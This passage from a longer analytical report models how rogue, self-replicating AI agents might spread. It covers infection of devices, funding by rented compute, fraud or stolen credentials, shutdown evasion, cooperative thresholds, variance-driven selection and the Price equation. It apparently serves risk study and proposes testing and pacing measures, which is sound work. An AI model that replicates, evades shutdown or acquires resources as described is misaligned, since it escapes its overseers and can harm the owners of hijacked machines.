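Tom's Hardware finds this unimpressive and calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. That total is correct, but it overstates how long the spread would take, because a growing population does the work in parallel. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, it would go from one to two million in under four weeks. The stronger objection is that the devices would have to stay infected throughout.

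### What could sustain such a population

Agents that don't steal machines have to pay for them. Air and colleagues credit METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In the epidemic model, acquiring resources affects b and K, and evading shutdown lowers μ. An agent that could do only one of these might still leave too few successors to sustain the population. The AI Security Institute found that leading models in 2025 were better at obtaining computing power than at keeping access to it.

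Income limits the growth of agents that rent their machines. Air and colleagues put the price of a single A100, a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models, at $1–2 an hour, or about $720–1,440 a month. An agent that earns less than its rent cannot keep running, and one that earns more can save for a successor. An agent that earns $1,500 a month and pays $1,000 in rent could cover a successor's first month after two months. If someone closed its account after one month, it would leave no successor, even though it was profitable.

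TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers describe agents that might, among other sources of income or access, sell their computing power on a freelancing site or steal credentials for commercial AI services. Household devices would probably earn little by selling computing power. Fifteen television boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day, which would bring in about three cents at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. A fleet as large as Kimwolf would earn about $4,500 a day if it sold its entire output, enough to rent perhaps 90–190 A100s. Stolen credentials would give agents a much better model at no cost, but the provider could cancel the credentials.

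Agents might also earn money through fraud and then rent computers legally. Cloud companies could make this harder by checking who their customers are, but they would have to check everyone who rents a powerful machine, including in countries with weak rules.

### Measured inputs and guesses

Researchers have measured some of the quantities in these models, usually under favourable conditions, and have no data on others.

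| Input | Best available evidence | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate per attempt | 6–81% in Palisade's tests, excluding refusals and models that never succeeded | The rate against defended machines |
| Time per copy | 30–60 minutes on data-centre processors; an estimated 28–150 hours on television boxes | The time needed to find a target |
| Removal rate μ | Mirai infections, of which 74–92% disappeared in 14 days | The rate for agents that hide or return |
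| Pool K | About two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet | How many machines could run a capable agent |
| Variation between agents, k | About 0.16 for SARS | Any value for AI agents |
| Supply of new founders | None | How often people would release agents or agents would escape |

The population grows only if b, the rate at which each agent produces new copies, exceeds μ, the rate at which agents are removed. Better estimates of copying time would not help much in predicting this, because b also depends on how quickly agents can find and break into new machines. A trial on a large, realistic network with active defenders would improve estimates of R, the ratio of b to μ, more than another test in which agents know their next target.

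Even good measurements might soon be out of date. The models above hold b, μ and K constant, but an agent might learn to use a new kind of device, which would enlarge the pool while defenders were still patching the old kind. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR warned that it may become much harder to place limits on what a system can do once it can replicate and adapt. Defenders can adapt too, and may use AI to find and patch weaknesses before an agent reaches them.

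## How cooperation among agents can create a critical population size

The models in the previous section leave out cooperation, which may raise each agent's chance of success as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka modelled this in October 2026 and found that cooperation can create a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even though the individual agents are the same.

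### When agents work alone

Crawley and Tanaka divide time into intervals of length τ, the average duration of one attempt to add agents. An attempt succeeds only if the new system can help with later attempts.

Suppose that each of N agents makes its own attempt and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The average population then changes according to

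τ dN/dt = κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

Additions and losses are both proportional to N, so whether the population grows doesn't depend on its size. It grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, for example, the population grows only if each agent's success rate is above 20%. This is equivalent to R exceeding 1, since R here is κq/μ.

### When agents work together

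Now suppose that all N agents join in a single attempt per interval, dividing up the work and sharing what they find. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new agents for every existing one. The equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The break-even success rate, p_crit, is still μ/κ, but now a group may reach it by getting larger.

To work out how p(N) depends on N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by a constant, B. They assume that a small increase in depth always turns the same fraction of the remaining failures into successes, and that N agents do N times as much useful work as one. Doubling the population therefore always adds the same amount of depth, which always cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion:

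p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a reference group of N_ref agents, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra members help. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and rearranging gives the critical population size:

(N_crit/N_ref)^β = (1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

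A solution exists only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise losses would cancel out the additions even if every attempt succeeded.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. The break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. Reducing that chance from 90% to 80% takes just under five doublings, which puts the critical size at about 463 agents. The last column of the table assumes that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

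| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average change per interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | none |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

The critical size is highly sensitive to the inputs. It would be about 86 if β were 0.07 and about 5,800 if β were 0.02. It would fall to about 90 if the 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, and rise to 1.7 million if defenders doubled the loss rate.

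The equation also describes only the average population. With 1,000 agents, the joint attempt fails 78% of the time, and the population shrinks by a fifth. Otherwise, it grows by 80%. This luck would average out in a large population if agents made separate attempts, but here they all depend on the same one. There is nearly a 40% chance of four failures in a row, which would take the population from 1,000 to below the critical size.

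### The Allee effect in ecology

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect. An Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, is a tendency for individuals to do better when there are more of them. In 1932, Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish exposed to toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. The effect is weak if a small population still grows, but more slowly, and strong if a small population shrinks. Animals that struggle to find a mate when few are left can show the strong form, and a fish stock below its critical size may keep declining even after fishing stops.

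Biologists have also studied such thresholds as a way to contain gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations. A drive with a threshold should die out after a small accidental release.

A strong Allee effect would give similar protection against escaped agents. A lone agent would be far below the critical size, and defenders who cut a population from 1,000 to 300 could expect the rest to dwindle without finding every agent. In a branching process with R above 1, by contrast, even a few survivors might restart the growth.

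### Whether the assumptions hold

The model assumes that a success is worth more to a larger group, because every member can use it to start κ successors. This is plausible if the group discovers a flaw that thousands of machines share. But if each success gave access to only ten machines, whatever the size of the group, the population could gain at most ten agents per interval. With μ at 0.2, it would lose more than ten per interval whenever it had over 50 members, so cooperation could not produce a takeoff.

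A constant μ implies that a large group is no easier to catch than a small one. The example is sensitive to this assumption, since a population of 1,000 would stop growing if its loss rate rose from 20% to just over 22%. Some agents may also be harder to remove than others. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a related model of cooperative and uncooperative AI systems, separates how much misbehaviour defenders can detect and fix from how quickly they correct it. Agents that defenders could not detect might survive however quickly the others were removed.

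Crawley and Tanaka also assume that machines and credentials do not run out. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, but unauthorised agents could use only the hardware they managed to take over. If κ falls in proportion to the share of suitable machines already occupied, as in the epidemic model, the population in the example could not grow at any size with a pool of 10,000 machines. With 20,000 machines, it would grow only while it had between about 570 and 4,800 agents.

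The model keeps the mix of agents fixed, so new agents must also be as capable as the old ones on average. Palisade's experiments did not meet this condition, because Claude Opus installed a weaker Qwen model. A population that grew this way would have a lower p(N) than one of the same size with the original mix of agents.

N agents may do less than N times the useful work of one, because they may repeat each other's searches or wait for a shared channel. Crawley and Tanaka repeated the example with different assumptions.

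| Useful work done by the group | Population sizes that grow |
| --- | --- |
| Proportional to N | above 463 |
| Proportional to N^0.72 | above 1,714 |
| Levels off, mostly within the first few thousand agents | above 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | 761 to 2,610 |

In the last two cases, no population grows if β is about 0.026 or less (when the work levels off) or 0.033 or less (when it peaks). The second row matters only if researchers work out β from the theory, because a value fitted to the results of real groups already includes any duplicated effort.

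### Evidence from groups of up to 1,024 agents

The largest experiment Crawley and Tanaka cite comes from *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of agents that cooperate without a central coordinator. The agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch. They could run the original but not read its code or use the internet. Each agent chose its own part of the work, announced it on a shared board, posted useful findings there and merged its code into a common version. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and had the same instructions.

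Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. For pandoc, a document converter, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. In the largest group, several agents took on the job of combining others' code, and when one agent's attempt failed, others with similar expertise took over the work. A group organised like this might keep working after losing some members.

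Crawley and Tanaka describe these gains as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Their formula behaves this way near the reference size. The pandoc results fit this pattern only loosely, since each doubling added about 2.4 points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. The researchers started the agents a few seconds apart, so the last of the 1,024 joined about an hour and three-quarters into the run, which may explain part of the slowdown.

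This evidence is indirect because rebuilding a program is very different from taking over a machine. A program has many parts that agents can write separately, and the group gets credit for each test it passes. An attempt to add an agent succeeds only if every step works, and extra agents may not help with a step that none of them can do.

Published data on cyber tasks is closer to the subject but covers at most 16 agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark that requires a working exploit of a known software weakness. One agent succeeded on 71.2% of tasks, and OpenAI's four-agent setting on 74.3%. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β separately for five levels of reasoning effort and obtained values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other inputs from their example, the critical size would range from about 1,800 agents down to 88. Each fit uses only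 three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger populations.

As Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge, the model does not show that any present population is near a threshold. Its success rates are illustrative, and nobody has published a measurement of how a group's chance of adding agents changes with its size.

### Where adding agents stops helping

Other studies have found that larger groups can do worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. The results ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily, to a 70% decline on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. Groups tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where it already succeeded more than about 45% of the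 time.

Breaking into a machine and installing a model is also a sequence of dependent steps, so these results suggest that β could be close to zero or even negative for parts of the process. The comparison is imperfect, because groups in that study had to split a fixed budget among their members, whereas an agent that joins an unauthorised population may bring its own computing power. This difference may explain why four agents still beat one on SEC-Bench Pro, even though the single agent scored well above 45%. Kim, Gu and colleagues' statistical model also explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is a rough guide to new tasks.

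Tanaka's research group found a limit on useful group size in the Flag Game, in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of about 16 did best, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian article on the research. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that clear instructions improved results more than extra agents did. However, agents looking for an exploit do not need to reach a consensus, because if one in a thousand finds a weakness, the others can check it by trying it.

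*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reported effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe its gains as logistic, meaning they eventually level off. The futurist Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the gains on hard problems are logarithmic at best and may stop altogether. He is writing about whether AI can rapidly improve itself, which requires much larger gains than a population threshold does. A threshold exists if p(N) eventually rises above μ/κ, even very slowly, so only a ceiling below that level would rule one out.

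Naam accepts that more agents finish work sooner. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, 128 agents had passed 30% of the pandoc tests by the 30-minute check, while 8 agents didn't reach that level until the 90-minute check. Speed alone could create a threshold, although Crawley and Tanaka hold τ constant. If cooperation halved the length of an attempt and defenders removed agents at the same daily rate, the population would lose about half as many agents per attempt. The break-even success rate in the example would drop from 20% to about 10%, and the group of 16 would no longer shrink.

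### Raising the population in steps

Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing, in which AI companies gradually increase the number of agents they deploy. Before each increase, a company would carry out ecological red teaming, which means putting groups of different sizes in a controlled environment and measuring how often they succeed at hacking or copying themselves out. The company would use the results to estimate the critical size and keep its deployed population below it. It would repeat the tests for each new generation of models, since more capable agents would have a lower critical size. Multi-agent tests such as Anthropic's have so far used groups of fixed size. Crawley and Tanaka see their proposal as an addition to the slower capability growth that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026.

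They acknowledge that such tests would be expensive but do not estimate the cost. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5.6 Sol is $30 per million output tokens. If each agent wrote a million tokens, a single run with 1,024 agents would cost about $31,000, not counting the text the agents read. Measuring β would require many runs. In the example, the success rate rises only from 10% with 16 agents to about 14% with 64, and detecting that difference with reasonable confidence takes about 900 attempts at each size. The output from those attempts would cost about $2.2 million. A leading AI company could afford this and would pay less than list price for its own models, but the cost grows in proportion to group size.

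Even an accurate value of β would not be enough to calculate the threshold. The values of κ and μ depend on defences and spare machines outside the company, which tests of its own agents cannot measure. It is also unclear which agents to count, because the model includes only those that would work together to expand. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, most of the agents that OpenAI started never used the message board.

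A company could also deploy the same number of agents but limit how many can cooperate. In the example, a single group of 1,000 would grow on average, while ten groups of 100 would each shrink if the groups could not communicate with each other. Isolation would help more here than in the naming games, where separate groups usually settled on the same word anyway. But it would have to be reliable, and OpenAI failed to isolate its agents reliably in July.

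## How expected value and variance decide which variants persist

The growth models in the last two sections assume that all agents are the same type. When a population contains several variants, the one that grows fastest over many periods eventually makes up most of it. That variant may not have the highest average growth, because long-run growth also depends on how much a variant's growth varies and whether its copies have good and bad periods at the same time.

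The theory comes from population biology and finance. None of the studies behind it tested populations of AI agents, so applying it to AI agents is an inference.

### A steady variant and a volatile one

Suppose variant A's population is multiplied by 1.10 every period. Variant B's is multiplied by 1.6 in a good period and by 0.7 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The arithmetic mean of B's growth factors is 1.15, so B grows faster than A on average.

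If each copy of B succeeds or fails independently, then in any period about half the copies in a large population grow by a factor of 1.6 and the other half shrink by a factor of 0.7. A thousand copies become about 500 × 1.6 + 500 × 0.7 = 1,150. These outcomes average out every period, so B grows steadily by a factor of about 1.15 per period and overtakes A.

If all copies of B share one shock per period, a thousand copies become either 1,600 or 700. One good period and one bad one, in either order, multiply the population by 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, while A grows by a factor of 1.21 over two periods. B's geometric mean growth, the constant factor per period that would give the same result, is √1.12, or about 1.058, compared with 1.1 for A, so A overtakes B in the long run.

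B loses ground because offspring numbers multiply from one generation to the next. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares an organism that has two offspring, each of which has two, with one that has three offspring, each of which has one. Both average two offspring per generation, but the first has four grandchildren and the second only three.

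The table gives population sizes as multiples of the starting size.

| Periods | A | B, separate luck | B, shared luck (median) | Chance that B is ahead of A with shared luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 38% |
| 50 | 117 | 1,084 | 17 | 24% |
| 100 | 13,800 | 1.17 million | 289 | 18% |

After 1,000 periods, the chance that B is ahead falls to about 0.2%. In *Natural selection with varying selection coefficients* (1973), the biologist John Gillespie proved the general result that selection favours the version of a gene with the highest geometric mean growth when good and bad periods affect all carriers alike.

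### Rare histories and the expected size

B's expected size is the same whether or not its copies share their luck. After 100 periods, it is 1.17 million times the starting size, about 85 times A's expected size. But when B's copies share their luck, B is smaller than A 82% of the time.

Most of this average comes from a few very lucky histories. Fewer than 3% of histories have 60 or more good periods out of 100, but they account for about 98% of B's expected size. About one history in 570 has at least 65 good periods, and these histories account for 86% of B's expected size.

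*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) shows that over a long enough time, almost all of an expected value like this comes from histories with one particular frequency of good periods. Histories with a higher frequency grow more but are too rare to contribute much, while those with a lower frequency are more common but grow too little. For B, the frequency is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.7), or about 70%. In such histories B grows by about 24% per period, while the chance of getting one falls by about 7.6% per period. The product, 1.244 × 0.924 = 1.15, is B's arithmetic mean growth. The expected size therefore keeps rising even though a population anywhere near that size becomes ever less likely.

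Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, found the same pattern in simulations that started with 100 individuals. They kept the mean growth factor at 1.005, so the expected population grew exponentially. In the most variable environments they tried, almost every population died out, and the average grew only because of a few exceptional runs.

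A limited supply of machines reduces the effect of these lucky histories. If the available machines could hold only 100,000 times the starting population, B's expected size after 100 periods would be at most about 12,900 times the starting size, slightly less than A's. Real agents do run out of machines, so the gap between their expected and typical population sizes would be smaller than in a model with unlimited machines.

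### The cost of variance

Most populations would fall somewhere between completely separate and completely shared luck. Let m be the mean growth factor of a copy, σ² its variance, and ρ the correlation between the growth factors of two copies in the same period. This ρ describes reproduction, so it may differ from the correlation between the copies' failures at work. By the same counting of pairs that gave the variance of failures, the average growth factor of N copies has variance

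σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

which approaches ρσ² as the population grows. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of this growth factor, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. For a value x close to m,

ln x ≈ ln m + (x − m)/m − (x − m)²/(2m²)

Averaged over many periods, the middle term is zero and the squared term becomes the variance. For a large population this gives

log growth ≈ ln m − ρσ²/(2m²)

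The last term, the variance penalty, is proportional to ρ, so it is close to zero for a large population whose copies succeed or fail independently. Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, introduced this way of splitting the variance of a type into the variance of its individuals and the correlations between them. They used it to unite several models that biologists had treated separately.

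B has a mean m of 1.15 and a variance σ² of 0.2025, so its log growth is about 0.140 − 0.077ρ. A's log growth is ln 1.10, or about 0.095. The two are equal when ρ is about 0.58, and B grows faster only when ρ is lower.

The approximation is less accurate when swings are as large as B's, and the exact break-even point depends on how the correlation arises. It is about 0.53 if all copies have the same outcome in some periods and independent outcomes in others, and about 0.56 if every period is moderately good or moderately bad for the whole population.

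The formula can be badly wrong for rare catastrophes. It gives a growth factor of 1.97 to a variant that doubles in 99 periods out of 100 and loses every copy in the other, but a single shared wipe-out ends that variant permanently. The variant has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 periods and almost no chance of lasting 1,000. If its copies failed independently, each with a 1% chance per period, the population would grow by a factor of 1.98 per period. Agents that all rent a model from one provider would be closer to the shared wipe-out case than agents that carry their own weights.

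### Small populations

Separate luck also has a cost when the population is small. In 1974, Gillespie considered a population whose total size stays at N and whose members have unrelated luck. Selection then favours the type with the higher value of

mean number of offspring − variance/N

Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, combined this result with the one for shared luck in a single formula. For types whose mean number of offspring m is close to 1,

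long-term fitness ≈ m − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only the penalty for shared luck remains when ρ is 1, and only the penalty for separate luck when ρ is 0. Suppose one variant leaves 1.01 successors on average with a variance of 2, while another leaves 1.00 with a variance of 1. If luck is separate (ρ = 0), selection favours the first variant only in populations of more than 100.

Correlation matters much more than separate luck in a large population. With 10,000 agents and a ρ of 0.01, the shared part of the penalty is about 50 times as large as the separate part. An operator therefore needs to measure ρ accurately, even when it is small, to predict which variant will take over.

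Even when each copy's luck is independent, variance in the number of successors puts a variant at a disadvantage because the members of a full population compete for space. When one copy leaves many successors, they take places that other copies of the same variant might have filled. More generally, a variant gains less from good luck when it is already common. Doubling its output raises a variant's share of the population from 10% to about 18%, but from 90% to only about 95%.

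### Bet-hedging

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it gives up some average success for less variable success. Schreiber illustrates this with organisms that live in either a dry or a wet environment, each with a probability of 50%. One type is a dry specialist, another is a wet specialist, and the third is a mixed type whose offspring are 25% dry specialists and 75% wet specialists. The table gives the number of offspring relative to the best possible result.

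| | Dry | Wet | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry specialist | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.742 |
| Wet specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.794 | 0.788 |

The wet specialist wins when each individual has its own environment, because it has the highest arithmetic mean fitness, but the mixed type wins when the whole population has a wet or dry year together. In a population of 500, the advantage shifts to the mixed type when the correlation between individuals' environments rises above about 0.4.

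The mixed type succeeds because its members respond differently to the same weather. The correlation between their numbers of offspring in the same year is only about 0.2, compared with 1 for the specialists. A lineage of agents could hedge in a similar way if its successors rented models from different companies or looked for different kinds of machine. The drawback is that some successors would be using a method that works less well on average.

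Dividing resources among many identical copies does not by itself protect a lineage from losing everything, because the copies can share the same weaknesses. Suppose that an agent has $10,000 and can give it all to one successor or $100 each to 100 successors, and that each successor has a 20% chance of losing its money to thieves. If the thefts are unrelated, the 100 successors together keep an average of $8,000, with a standard deviation of $400, and have almost no chance of losing everything. If the thieves use one trick that works on either all of the successors or none, the lineage has a 20% chance of losing everything, the same as with a single successor.

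The same contrast holds for variant B. If outcomes were independent, as few as two copies that pooled and redivided their gains every period would grow by a factor of about 1.103, just enough to beat A. If ρ were 0.6, no number of copies would beat A.

Okabe and colleagues also found that adding individuals protected a population from extinction less than a standard calculation implied. The calculation treated the lineages of 100 founders as independent, which made it unlikely that all of them would die out. In the simulations, the lineages went through the same good and bad periods, and the population died out more often than the calculation predicted. Okabe and colleagues note that individuals that spread to places with different histories would survive much better.

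A hedge can include an option that would fail on its own. In one example, a risky habitat multiplies its population by 1.2 two-thirds of the time and by 0.7 otherwise, while a safe habitat always multiplies it by 0.98. A population living only in the safe habitat would slowly die out, but geometric mean growth is highest when about 15% of offspring go there, because they reduce losses in bad years. In the simulations, some mixture of the two habitats also gave the best chance of survival, although the best proportion depended on the number of generations considered.

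### Competition in many separate places

According to Frank, the idea that evolution maximises geometric mean growth "misleads as often as it helps", partly because the outcome depends on where variants compete. If A and B compete for one pool of machines and all copies of B have the same luck, A eventually takes over. The result changes if there are many pools, each with its own luck, a case the geneticist Howard Levene first analysed in 1953.

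Imagine many computing clusters, each of which fills up with agents every period. A good or bad period affects all the copies of B in one cluster but is unrelated to what happens in the others. Afterwards, the agents spread out evenly again. If B has a share q of the agents, its share in a cluster becomes

1.6q / [1.6q + 1.1(1 − q)] after a good period, and
0.7q / [0.7q + 1.1(1 − q)] after a bad one

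When B's share is 10%, these come to 13.9% and 6.6%, which average 10.3%, so B becomes more common. When its share is 50%, they average 49.1%, so B becomes less common. The population settles at 27.5% B, and both variants persist.

This follows from the diminishing returns described above. A rare variant can make full use of a lucky period because most of its competitors are of the other type, while a common variant competes mostly with its own copies. The most numerous variant in one cluster could therefore be a poor predictor of which variants will survive across a whole network.

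### When only the top scorers continue

Variance is sometimes an advantage. Suppose a developer tests many agents and copies only those that score above a cutoff. One variant's scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while another's have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the shares that pass are as follows.

| Cutoff | Mean 10, standard deviation 1 | Mean 9, standard deviation 3 |
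| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 97.7% | 63.1% |
| 10.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 12 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 13 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

A lenient cutoff favours the steady variant, while a strict one favours the erratic variant, even though that variant scores worse on average. If the developer tests equal numbers of both and uses a cutoff of 13, about 98.5% of the agents that pass are erratic, and their average score is 14.4. But if those scores were due to luck, their successors will average only 9, and the developer will have replaced most of the better variant's agents with copies of the worse one.

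The erratic variant benefits only if its copies' scores are at least partly independent. If all the copies got the same score in each round, the whole variant would fail in 91% of rounds. A developer who kept nothing below the cutoff would probably eliminate the variant in the first round.

Variance can also help when the typical outcome is failure. Okabe and colleagues held the geometric mean growth factor at 0.95, so every population would eventually die out, and varied how much growth fluctuated. Populations with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations, because a run of good luck could postpone extinction. For the same reason, an AI agent variant with more variable growth might outlast a steadier one if defenders were removing agents faster than either variant could replace them.

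People choosing among many candidates often strongly prefer top performers, and a developer may have good reasons to do the same. If one brilliant solution is worth more than a hundred adequate ones, an erratic agent may be the right choice for that task. This becomes dangerous when the developer then uses the same agent for work where its worst results matter as much as its best.

### Steady reproduction and catastrophic harm

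The variance in all these formulas is variance in the number of successors a variant leaves. Harm to people affects selection only if it changes that number. A variant can therefore reproduce steadily and still carry a risk of catastrophe.

Consider two variants that both grow by a factor of exactly 1.10 every period. Each copy of the first does $1 of damage per period. Each copy of the second has a one-in-a-billion chance per period of doing $1 billion of damage, and otherwise does none. Their expected harm and growth are the same, so selection favours neither. With a million copies of each, the first variant causes $1 million of damage every period, while the second causes none in 99.9% of periods and at least $1 billion in the rest.

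Selection could even favour the more dangerous variant. Suppose a third variant avoids the risk of a billion-dollar accident by checking its work, but the time this takes lowers its growth factor to 1.09. If the two start in equal numbers, the variant that skips the checks will outnumber the careful one by about 2.5 to 1 after 100 periods.

People might respond to an accident by shutting down every copy of the variant responsible. Selection would then act against that variant, but only after the accident. A population held at one million copies would go 1,000 periods on average before its first accident, and until then its growth would look the same as a harmless variant's. Operators would have to look for dangerous behaviour directly, since neither popularity nor steady growth is evidence of safety.

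*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. In the model, a design's fitness may correlate with its value to people but not fully determine it. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, catastrophes can occur even when fitness has reached its maximum. The lineage exponent, the model's measure of long-run success, takes an arithmetic mean within each generation and a geometric mean across generations.

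### Kelly and Samuelson

An investor would recognise the comparison between A and B. Economists have argued for decades about whether it is wise to maximise long-run growth, but that is a separate question from which variant will persist.

In 1956, John Kelly studied a gambler who bets on a long series of horse races and always reinvests the winnings. As *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains, a gambler who maximises expected wealth puts everything on one horse and is ruined the first time it loses. Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead, which is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth. Most models of bet-hedging in biology use this idea, replacing the gambler with a lineage and the horses with possible environments.

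An investor following Kelly's rule who had to choose between A and B would choose A. If the investor could mix them and restore the same proportions after each period, the best mixture would have 27.5% in B and grow by a factor of about 1.107 per period, faster than either alone. The separate clusters settled at the same share of B because the same equation determines both.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating Kelly's rule as generally correct. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (Samuelson 2011, a reprint of a 1971 paper), he accepts that an investor who follows the rule is virtually certain to end up richer than one who doesn't, given enough time. But people differ in how much they value extra wealth and fear losing what they have. Economists represent these preferences with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level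 of wealth, and assume that a rational person maximises expected utility. Kelly's rule does this if utility is the logarithm of wealth. Samuelson showed that for a large family of other utility functions, the rule is never the best choice and does not become a good approximation to it as the number of periods grows.

Eden and colleagues help explain why more time does not settle the matter. For many utility functions, one frequency of good periods dominates the expected-utility calculation, and generally not the typical one. The table applies their formulas to variant B, treating it as an investment and assuming that all copies share the same luck.

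| What the investor maximises | Frequency of good periods that dominates | Steady growth factor that is equally good | Choice between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected wealth | 70% | 1.15 | B |
| Expected logarithm of wealth | 50% | 1.058 | A |
| Expected value of −1/wealth | 30% | 0.974 | A |

The investor in the last row is so afraid of losses that they consider B as bad as losing 2.6% of everything in each period. The investor in the first row prefers B because of histories that will almost certainly not occur. All three investors use the same probabilities and differ only in how they value the outcomes.

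In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, the finance professor William Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly's rule in practice but accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He illustrates one of them by simulating 1,000 runs of 700 bets that each returned an average of $1.14 per dollar. A gambler who started with $1,000 and followed Kelly's rule ended with a median of about $17,000, and 166 runs ended with more than $100,000. But 130 runs made no profit, and the worst ended with $18. Betting half as much reduced the number of runs without a profit to 46, but only one run ended with more than $100,000. Ziemba concludes that the rule is valuable if investors understand its risks and, where necessary, bet less than it recommends.

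Part of the dispute is about the phrase "better in the long run". Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who pointed out that an investor with a higher average logarithm of growth eventually gets ahead of a competitor and stays ahead forever. Markowitz thought it reasonable to call this doing better in the long run, but added that it does not follow that a person with a finite life should invest that way. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 paper, Samuelson similarly conceded that someone maximising the logarithm would almost certainly beat him over enough rounds, but he still preferred to act on his own taste for risk.

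Variant A will probably outnumber variant B because of how growth compounds, even if the agents have no preference about risk and nobody wants A to be more common. This result therefore gives an operator no reason to prefer A. Geometric mean growth is the right measure for predicting which variant will be common, but an estimate of expected harm must also include the rare histories in which B grows enormously. If every agent did the same small amount of damage and machines were unlimited, B's expected damage in the hundredth period would be 85 times A's, even though B would probably be the smaller population.

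Eden and colleagues take no position on how much weight such rare histories deserve, which is a question about values. They cite Chichilnisky, who argues that decision theory should take account of the fear of catastrophe, and Russell, who regards people as fanatics if tiny chances of enormous rewards determine their choices.

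## How selection and inheritance change the traits of a population

When one variant outgrows another, all the traits its agents inherit become more common, whether or not those traits helped it grow. The average agent in a population can therefore become more dangerous even if no individual agent changes.

### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that natural selection needs only three conditions and can occur without genes. Agents must differ from one another (variation), successors must resemble the agents they came from (inheritance), and the differences must affect how many successors an agent leaves (unequal reproduction).

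Suppose some agents give up when a provider closes their account, while others open a new one. If agents copy their instructions to their successors, and the persistent agents leave more successors, persistence becomes more common. If an operator instead writes fresh instructions for every new agent, persistent agents may still leave more successors, but those successors will be no more persistent than the successors of other agents.

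The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI models already meet all three conditions. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his case: models differ, successive versions form lines of descent, and the market keeps the successful ones.

### The Price equation

George Price published a general equation for selection in the early 1970s. Let z be an agent's value for some trait, such as its chance of committing a harmful act, and let w be the number of successors it leaves, counting the agent itself if it is still running. From one generation to the next,

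change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w × Δz]/w̄

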